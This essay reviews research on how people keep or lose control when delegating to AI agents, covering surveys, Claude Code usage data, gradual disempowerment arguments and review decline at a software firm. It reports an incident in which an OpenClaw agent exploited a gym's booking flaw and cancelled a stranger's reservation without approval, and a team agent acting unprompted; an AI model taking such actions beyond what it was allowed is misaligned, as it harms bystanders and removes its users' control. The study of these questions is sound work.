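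Another explanation is that people's response to a machine partner depends on what they believe about it. Stenzel and colleagues had participants share a task with a humanoid robot, with each responding to a different shape on a screen. Participants reacted faster when their shape appeared on their own side, a sign that they were keeping track of the robot's part as well as their own. This happened only when the researchers had introduced the robot as an intelligent, active agent, and not when they had described the same robot as a passive machine that followed fixed rules. If this explanation is right, a conversational AI that seems to have intentions might restore some of the feeling people lost when they shared a task with simple computers.

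Both explanations could be partly true. The robot in the second experiment had a head and arms, so its success doesn't show that belief is enough without a body. Neither experiment measured the sense of agency directly. Binding would be hard to use for this, because researchers measure it over intervals of about a second or less, and a coding agent may work for twenty minutes before it produces anything. Le Besnerais and colleagues suggest studying people who edit a text together online, where researchers can record and control what each partner does. One of the partners could be a language model.

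### An AI agent in work teams

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, a conversational agent at a large technology company. It joined the group chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. It answered requests and also acted unprompted, for example by filing bugs, scheduling meetings or telling people privately that their tone was unhelpful. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, who had worked with it for between a week and five months.

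They asked people about their experience and did not measure the sense of agency or joint agency. They mostly use "agency" to mean people's power to decide how the agent worked in their team, and whether people felt they had it.

Users who felt they could set the terms tended to treat the agent's failures as part of an experiment. One compared it to a puppy, not yet trustworthy but full of potential. A user who felt the agent had been "thrust upon us" resented it for speaking up. The lack of choice may not fully explain the resentment, since people who dislike a tool for other reasons may be quicker to remember that they never asked for it. The researchers also chose participants for their varied opinions, so the interviews can't show how common each reaction was.

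The power to set limits didn't help people who didn't know they had it. Team Agent could start private conversations only with people on a list, which was supposed to include only those who had agreed, but one user complained that she couldn't remember anyone on the team accepting messages from it. She felt powerless even though a setting would have stopped the messages, whereas Chen and Zhang's participants felt more in control when they could choose which key to press, even though the choice had no effect.

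Several users wanted the agent to earn its autonomy. One compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Another complained, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams set up trial periods. One treated the agent as a new hire and limited it to low-stakes work in the team's internal chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

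This is a reasonable way to decide how much to delegate, but it works less well with an AI agent than with a person. A new colleague who can track down a difficult bug probably also knows not to bother a vice-president with it. Team Agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Users noticed that it did some things very well and others very badly, in combinations they wouldn't expect from a person, so its success at one task didn't help them much in predicting how it would do at the next. They also couldn't always tell whether it had learned. A user who told it to stop responding so much got a friendly "Sure" and had no idea what, if anything, had changed in its memory.

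An agent shared by a whole team creates a further problem, because each member has to live with the instructions others give it. One user said it was like having an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Much as in the household-robot survey, some of the control a person gives up goes to other people. The agent also affected how people talked to each other. Some users felt watched and moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. Another user found that colleagues had stopped answering requests for help in the group chat because the agent's reactions made them think someone was dealing with the problem.

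Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams consent to an agent before it arrives and enable its powers gradually. They base this on interviews at a company whose staff are unusually keen to try new AI. The research team included the agent's developers, but they took no part in the interviews or analysis and saw only anonymised quotations.

Users disagreed about whether the agent was a partner. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team said she trusted a sociable agent more. Another user called the agent a "lifesaver" but rejected the idea that it was a teammate, and she did not want it to praise her or act human. She could imagine it doing some good by criticising her behaviour in the team chat when no colleague dared to.

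## Whether people who say they want control keep it when they use AI agents

Team Agent's users described their own experience, but people who answer surveys about AI agents often have to imagine using one. Many survey respondents say they would keep close control of an agent. Usage records seem to show the opposite, because people who have used an agent for months often let it act without asking. But the people in the surveys and the people in the records are probably mostly different, and they were deciding about different things, so the contrast doesn't show that people don't mean what they say about control.

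### What people say

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. 61% said they wanted more control over "how AI is used in their lives", and 57% thought they had little or no control. The sample is unusually good for this subject because Pew Research Center, the nonpartisan organisation that ran the survey, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult had some chance of taking part.

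The wording is less helpful because it doesn't say who is using the AI. A woman who resents a company for screening her job application with AI could ask for more control and still be happy for an agent to book her flights. A majority of the same respondents were open to AI helping them with everyday tasks. The survey shows that people feel AI is being imposed on them, which is a different complaint from having given too much control to their own agent.

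A British poll came closer to the question. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports that 84% of 2,000 adults would give AI only moderate or low access to their lives, or none at all. That figure combines three quite different answers:

| What respondents would accept | Share |
|---|---|
| No control for the AI | 34% |
| The AI prepares things and waits for approval | 27% |
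| The AI does routine tasks and asks permission for important ones | 23% |

So half the sample would accept an agent if they could approve either everything it does or only what matters most. Age made a large difference. Among people over 55, 47% would refuse to give an agent control, while 20% of those aged 25 to 34 were comfortable giving it a lot.

TechRadar names the polling company, Censuswide, but not the client that paid for the survey. It quotes only one person, a lawyer who wants a debate about liability for AI. If the client sells legal advice, it would gain from a finding that people are worried.

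Answers vary much more when researchers ask about particular tasks. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. The workers first talked aloud about their jobs, and considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. Then they rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the task completely for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

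The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3, and several workers there said they would accept help with organising their work but not with creating it.

The same workers rated how much they would need to be involved, on a scale from 1 (the AI handles the task alone) through 3 (an equal partnership) to 5 (the AI can't function without continuous human involvement). Equal partnership was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than a panel of AI experts thought was technically necessary.

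Distrust of the AI could also explain this apparent wish for more control than the task requires. Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker who distrusts the AI will give a high number even if she would love to be rid of the task. Of the 28% of workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work, 45% mentioned its accuracy or reliability. Only 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities, a group of concerns that included wanting to keep control of decisions. Most of the reluctance in this study therefore seems to be about results, as the second view predicts.

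### From approving actions to interrupting them

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

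Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, which is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced people.

These two trends are compatible, even though one looks like giving up control and the other looks like taking it back. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A programmer who approves each action can reject the proposed edit, so she has no need to interrupt. If she has turned on auto-approve, the edit goes ahead unless she stops it. She interrupts more often because she now controls the agent by stopping it instead of approving each step.

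It is possible to work out how strong this effect would have to be to explain the whole rise. Let *a* be the share of turns people interrupt when they approve each action, and *b* the share they interrupt with auto-approve on. If new users auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, then:

*0.8 × a + 0.2 × b = 5%*

*0.6 × a + 0.4 × b = 9%*

The solution is *a* = 1% and *b* = 21%, so people would have to interrupt about 1% of turns without auto-approve and 21% with it. The calculation is rough because it assumes that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns. A difference that large is possible, but something else is probably contributing. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, and may attempt harder tasks that need more of their input anyway.

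Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. Some of them clearly are, since about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. A person can interrupt for either of those reasons without having checked the agent's work.

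The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the same figures as evidence that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred. In a later analysis, Anthropic reported an average of about ten actions per turn, so the agent might take a thousand actions in those hundred turns. A user on the default settings would be asked to approve each one, while a user with auto-approve on would let nearly all of them pass and interrupt only a handful of times. That might still be better supervision if most of the thousand approvals would have been the rubber stamping that Feng and colleagues worry about.

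The agent also returns some decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. A user with auto-approve on can therefore still make some important decisions without watching for them, but only those the agent raises. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

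Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that people can safely give it more freedom. It also uses these results to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." The auto-approve and interruption rates are fairly simple counts, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. The claim that users supervise well is an interpretation, and supporting it would require evidence about how many of the agent's mistakes they catch.

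### Who plans and who carries out the work

People can turn on auto-approve and still set the goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

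On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the example of the shop that charges customers twice, the programmer might decide to block the second payment rather than refund it afterwards, and let the agent find the right file. This is close to what many of the British respondents said they wanted, which was to let an agent do routine work if they could decide the important things.

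Claude Code's users also kept more control than some experts think programmers need. The AI experts in Shao and colleagues' study judged that agents could handle most of a computer programmer's tasks with no human involvement, yet the users kept most of the planning. They may have enjoyed planning, or they may have thought the agent was less capable than the experts did.

The 70% figure has limitations, however. It gives a choice of payment system the same weight as a choice of button colour if the classifier labels both as meaningful. It may also credit users with a decision when they only pick one of three approaches the agent proposed. The analysis excludes non-interactive runs, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. People presumably decide least in them, so the average across all use of the agent is probably lower.

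The agent worked longer between instructions when it did more of the planning. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### Agents in the browser

People mostly use Claude Code to write software. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, using records from millions of people between July and October 2025. Most of the researchers work for Perplexity. They counted a query as agentic only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email.

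Personal errands made up 55% of these queries. The most common tasks were helping with course exercises, summarising research and editing documents. When shopping, people mostly used the agent to find products or summarise information about them, and buying something wasn't among the ten most common tasks. That could mean people prefer to make purchases themselves, but it could equally be because people look at far more things than they buy, as they did long before agents.

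Yang and colleagues warn that their results should not be read as a measure of how much people automate. Someone who has the agent compare ten laptops may have delegated only the tedious part and kept the decision. The records would include the agent's work but not what the person was doing in other windows.

Some of the queries may not have been a choice to delegate. Software predicts from what a person types whether they want the agent to act, and turns the agent on if so. In Perplexity's tests, about one in ten of the queries that triggered browser control showed no intent to have the agent act.

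How much control users keep depends partly on which product they use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of agents on the market, notes that Comet runs on its own once started, while ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. A careful Comet user might therefore appear to give up more control than a careless ChatGPT Agent user.

The same request can also lead to very different amounts of delegation. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical queries in two other Perplexity products, a search tool and an agent called Computer. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search tool. People who used Computer then used more of their follow-up questions to check and extend the work. Matching the queries makes the tasks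 similar, but people who open Computer probably already want it to do the work, so the comparison can't show that the product alone made people delegate more.

### Whether users and survey respondents are the same people

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the people who refuse agents don't use them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and the rest had used only ChatGPT. If these users resembled the British sample, about 340 of every 1,000 would want to give an agent no control, while fewer than ten had used Codex. Those few could all come from the other 660, in which case they could auto-approve everything without anyone acting against their stated wishes.

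Adoption was much higher in organisations, where 17.3% of users had used Codex in the same period, though employers may have required some of them to use it. Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January, so its users may come to resemble the public more. OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers.

Even among people who have an agent, a small group of enthusiasts accounts for a disproportionate share of the use. The first group to get Comet made up 4.3% of its users but made 18.9% of the agentic queries. Claude Code's most experienced users must be unusual too. Anthropic's figures on experience, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person needed about five a day, including weekends.

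Self-selection could produce the rise in auto-approve without anyone changing their behaviour. In an invented example, 1,000 people start using an agent, of whom 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. If all 200 stay but only 300 of the others do, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, which is roughly what Anthropic found. Some people probably did change, but we can't tell how many from averages for people at different stages.

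Wanting to hand over work does not fully explain who uses AI, though. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records from around the start of 2025 of how people used Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Some of these occupations may be small and would account for little use anyway. But the result fits the researchers' suggestion that early use depends more on who is quick to try new technology than on who wants help.

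### Work that is easy to check and undo

A programmer can test a change her agent made, compare the new code with the old and restore the old version if she doesn't like it. She no longer approves each action, but she can still reject the result. The Lisbon traveller who lets an agent buy a nonrefundable ticket has no comparable way to undo the purchase.

The records suggest that people use agents mainly where they have this protection. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic examined among customers who build products on its models, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. *How are AI agents used? (2026)*, which studies the software tools that agents use, also notes earlier findings that agents able to take actions are concentrated in computer-based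 work.

This pattern doesn't prove that easy checking makes people willing to give up control. Programmers built the first agents for programming, so agents would be common there even if nobody cared about undoing mistakes. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will follow. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take nearly as much effort as doing it.

Anthropic found that people were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. This seems to count against the explanation that people give up control only when work is easy to check, which might lead one to expect more involvement in complex tasks. However, complex work isn't always hard to check. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, is very difficult to write,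 but a programmer can test one by feeding it code. It is also impractical to approve each of several hundred steps, even for a programmer who would prefer to. Both percentages are probably too high, because Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The household-robot survey by Yang, Patel and colleagues is better evidence on this point because the same people would let a robot do low-risk chores by itself but not tasks where a mistake could hurt someone. The robots were imagined, but the British respondents who would let an agent do only routine tasks made a similar distinction.

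### Broad questions and particular tasks

"How much control would you give an AI agent?" is hard to answer without knowing what the agent would be doing. A respondent may think of her bank account and say none. If she asks an agent to rename 300 photographs the next day and doesn't watch, she hasn't changed her mind, because her answer was about a different task.

The variation in Shao and colleagues' survey supports this, and a single question about AI at work would have missed nearly all of it. Workers tended to want automation less for tasks they enjoyed or where they worried about losing their jobs, though both relationships were fairly weak. Most tasks had an average rating between 2 and 4, with only 7.11% at 4 or above and 6.16% at 2 or below.

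People may also answer differently when the choice is hypothetical. In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments and Schaap and colleagues' investment experiments, people held on to control slightly less when the choice was real. These differences are too small to explain why a public that mostly wants to approve an agent's actions mostly auto-approves them, so hypothetical answers are probably only a small part of the explanation.

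### Learning from experience

Anthropic's preferred explanation is "a steady accumulation of trust" in the agent, because the share of sessions on auto-approve rose gradually with experience. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. This is what the second view predicts, although Anthropic's staff have more reason than most to trust the product.

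The same trend could have more mundane causes. New users start with a setting that makes them approve each action, and some may take weeks to discover that they can change it. Others may change it because they are tired of clicking, rather than because they have concluded that the agent is reliable. People who had bad experiences may also have left, a problem that affects Beacock and colleagues' study of chatbot users too.

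A person's knowledge of the task may matter as much as how long she has used the tool. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never written code counts as an expert if she can tell the agent exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must follow, and notices when it gets one wrong.

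The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with about five for each one from a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely as novices' to end in success that Anthropic could verify, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

So the people best able to judge the agent's work let it do more between instructions, perhaps because they could rely on catching its mistakes at the end. But the classifier rated people as more expert partly because they gave precise directions, which may let an agent do more before it has to stop, regardless of the person's expertise. The difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, so it is less likely to be explained by experts choosing bigger tasks.

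Experience doesn't lead everyone to delegate. Few players in the bargaining game wanted to use the delegate again, though they couldn't easily see that it might have earned them more. Programmers get that kind of evidence several times a day when their tests pass, so experience may reduce people's wish for control mainly where they can see how well the agent is doing.

### Data that would separate the explanations

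These explanations can all be partly true, and existing records mix them together. They make different predictions, though, that researchers could test.

| Possible explanation | What researchers could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users are unusual people | Give an agent to a random sample of survey respondents | Most go on approving each action, even after months |
| The work is easy to undo | Let people undo the agent's actions in some tasks but not in others | They auto-approve less when they can't undo |
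| Survey questions are too broad | Ask people about agents in general, then about a task they are about to start | Only the second answer matches what they do |
| People learn to trust the agent | Follow the same people from their first session, including those who quit | Individuals turn on auto-approve after the agent does well |
| People keep the default | Start some new users with auto-approve on, at random | Most people keep whichever setting they were given |

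The experiment on default settings may be the most important, because its result affects how to interpret all the usage records. People mostly left the dial on Collier and colleagues' robot arm where it started. If they treat an agent's settings the same way, then how often they use auto-approve is weak evidence of what they want. It would be unwise to run this experiment on agents that can spend money or delete files, but a company could run it on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

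A company could follow individuals without running an experiment by connecting what they say with what they do. Anthropic (2025) has come fairly close with its own staff, surveying 132 engineers and researchers, interviewing 53 people and studying internal records of Claude Code. A similar study of ordinary customers could ask them, before they first use the agent and again after their hundredth session, how much control they want. If their answers had changed along with their settings, they would have changed their minds. If they still said they wanted to approve each action but left auto-approve on, there would be a real gap between what they say they want and what they do.

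Researchers also need to know whether people who auto-approve are paying attention. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. These users can stop any of their agents, but they can't watch them all. A company could measure how soon users interrupt an agent after it makes a mistake, and how often they don't interrupt at all. These measurements could help it distinguish users who now supervise instead of approving each action from users who have stopped looking.

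## Whether people choose the control they lose

Users who no longer check what their agents do may never have decided to stop. People who hold the fourth view think this could happen on a much larger scale. Control could pass to machines because of pressure from a competitor, because an employer decides it should, or because nobody notices what they are handing over. If so, experiments on what people would pay to keep control are little help in predicting how much they will have, since they may never get to choose.

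### How people could lose influence without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this argument about whole societies, focusing on people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the systems serve people mainly because they can't run without them. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them fairly content. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want, so companies make those things.

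If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence politics, which would make it harder for governments to protect people's incomes. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to make each system do what its designers intend.

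People might not object for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction. Their historical evidence mostly concerns the first step of the argument, that states have tended to extend schooling and political rights when they needed their citizens, while the later steps are forecasts.

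Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, also expects the loss to be hard to notice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says it "could feel like a convenience, a relief." Millions of decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself, might together leave no human deciding anything. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking this loss by identifying which groups of decision-makers can settle a question and how many people those groups contain.

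Suppose three managers decide whom to hire by majority vote. Their company could replace their vote with an automated decision. It could also give two AI systems a vote each, so that a majority is three votes out of five. The managers would then have to be unanimous to hire anyone without an AI system's vote. Or the company could leave all the votes with the managers but have an AI system first cut 200 applications to five. Boudreaux calls this agenda control and thinks it is the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because the managers would never hear about the candidates the AI system left out.

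The futurist Jamais Cascio described much the same situation in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a collection of experts' predictions for 2035. He thought the effect could be minor as long as people can choose something that isn't on the list. A manager who can ask for all 200 applications keeps more control than one who can't, but she will ask only if she suspects something is missing.

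### When a rival delegates first

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into delegating decisions to AI. In an invented example, two furniture shops, Ash and Birch, each make $10 million a year with managers who set the prices and order the stock. Each shop's owners would give up $2 million a year to keep people in charge, so the current arrangement is worth $12 million a year to them.

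An AI system could make the same decisions faster, without asking anyone. If only one shop delegates, it wins customers from the other, so its profit rises to $11 million and its rival's falls to $6 million. If both delegate, neither has an advantage and both make $10 million again. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Ash's owners, including the $2 million at which they value human control.

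| | Birch's managers decide | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's managers decide | $12 million | $8 million |
| Ash delegates | $11 million | $10 million |

Ash keeps its managers in charge as long as Birch does. But suppose Birch gets new owners who don't care about control and choose to delegate. Ash's owners are now better off delegating too, because $10 million is more than $8 million. They end up with the same profit as before, but lose the control they valued.

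If the AI system improves until the first shop to delegate would make $15 million, Ash delegates no matter what Birch does. Even if Birch's old owners are still there, they reason the same way, and both shops lose something they wanted to keep. When the head start was worth only $1 million, the owners just needed to trust each other not to delegate. At $15 million, each would be tempted to break any agreement that nobody enforced.

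The result depends on the shops gaining mainly at each other's expense. If the AI system also cut waste, so that both made $13 million after delegating, the owners would be better off than at the start, even counting the control they lost. They would be trading control for results, as the second view describes. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete. This prediction will be wrong wherever human checks catch mistakes that cost more than the delay.

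Ash's owners did make a choice, although Birch had removed the option they liked best. Their managers had no choice at all.

### When an employer decides

Some employers give their staff little choice about using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

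Their own study covers a milder case at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The target was for output, but developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used either of the two tools whose records the researchers had, although some of those developers may have left before the tools became available.

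He and colleagues studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. People's power to approve changes had weakened in the meantime:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
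|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, so they were carefully checking more pull requests than before. But the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

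Late in the study, the company decided to approve some changes automatically, but much of the rest of the decline seems to have happened because there were more proposals than the available people could check. This fits the fourth view well, since a target for output can reduce human control without anyone choosing that result.

It is less clear that the target caused the decline in review. Output barely changed when the target was announced and rose as individual developers adopted AI, so review might have thinned anyway. Review was also thin in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from AI developers and other large organisations, found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted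 changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

The loss of review may also have done little harm. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, though this measure misses many defects. The records don't include how reviewers felt. Some may have resented approving code they had no time to read, and others may have been glad to let an AI system check routine changes.

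### When a user doesn't know which means she has handed over

People can give up more control than they realise even when they have no boss or competitor to worry about. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his AI agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks by itself.

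The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him to the top of the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top to test whether the software checked who was cancelling. The software didn't check, and Andrew moved up to third. When he told the agent to undo this, it said it couldn't put the other person back.

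Andrew set the goal and left the means to the agent, as people do with almost any useful agent. He probably assumed it could do only what a member could do on the gym's website, but it could do anything the booking software failed to prevent. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, said the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation.

Andrew probably could not have avoided this by giving better instructions. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether he was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". He also works in the AI industry, so inexperience is a poor explanation. He had some warning, because the agent had already told him that it had booked beyond the gym's limit. But he then only asked what was possible, and the agent responded by acting. If it had been set to ask before cancelling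 anything, he could have refused, whereas being able to stop the agent did not help once the place was gone.

Andrew asked an AI agent for a place in a gym class, and the person at the top of the list, who had not delegated anything, lost a place to the agent. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that nothing in the account suggests anyone told that person why. It adds that the Australian offences covering such conduct require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. No charges have been reported.

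This is one incident, known mostly from the user's own account, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. People may more commonly delegate without noticing through ordinary software updates. Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, told The Indian Express that people may learn to delegate more and more as companies build automation into products their customers already use, such as Microsoft Office. Someone who delegates this way might start using an agent without ever deciding to.

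### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot that only answers questions can also affect how much a person's decisions are their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two others work for Anthropic.

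They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it than she really does. It might also write her a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

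A person can keep control in the sense of setting goals and approving actions, and still be disempowered if an AI system has misled her about the facts. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

Transcripts rarely reveal people's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude rate this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. In a severe case of what they call reality distortion potential, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against her. In a severe case of action distortion potential, a user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

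Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion potential, the most common kind, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that action distortion was severe in one in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three kinds occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. People who mainly use AI for code may therefore see very few such cases.

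Some transcripts also showed that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message may not tell the chatbot.

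Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

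That last result supports the fourth view, because people can't object to a loss they don't know about. For the other results, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who asks what to text her boyfriend and gets a finished message may have wanted one. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and we don't know how they would have rated a different answer. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may also have changed.

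### Whether people can take control back

Critics of the fourth view can reply that people are free to withdraw. Andrew could uninstall his agent, and a user who regrets letting Claude write her messages can write the next one herself. This is a good answer for personal errands, at least while people still know how to do them, but it is weaker when companies compete. Ash could put its managers back in charge, but if Birch didn't do the same, Ash's owners would go from $10 million to $8 million.

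Boudreaux worries about losses that a whole society couldn't reverse. People might no longer have the skills to take decisions back, and AI systems might be so embedded in institutions that removing them would be very expensive. If AI systems held the power, they would also have to agree to return it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. For example, a bank could have its staff decide on loans without AI for a week each year to see whether they still can.

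*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while businesses and governments still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their leverage, which would undermine the most extreme predictions. A stall would do less to protect control within a workplace, since human review already declined at He and colleagues' company with the AI tools of 2025 and early 2026.

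Delegation can also free people to make choices they care about more. Lia DiBello, another contributor to Pew Research Center's collection, thought technology had always done this by taking over mundane thinking. Even Boudreaux says his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. But he worries that he'll accept whatever a model gives him, so he tries to write down his own ideas before asking it.

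Such gains may not all last, as some of Beacock and colleagues' participants feared, but they are a serious objection to the idea that delegation must leave people worse off. They don't refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though, because a person can have more control over her own projects while people in general have less influence over the economy, which is close to what relative disempowerment means.

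Another reply is that unequal power at work is much older than AI. The chief technology officer could have demanded twice the output without offering any AI tools, and developers would have had just as little say. In the same collection, the researcher danah boyd urged people to ask "Who has power over whom?" On this account, workers lose control to employers who use machines, rather than to the machines, and the remedies are familiar, such as unions and labour law.

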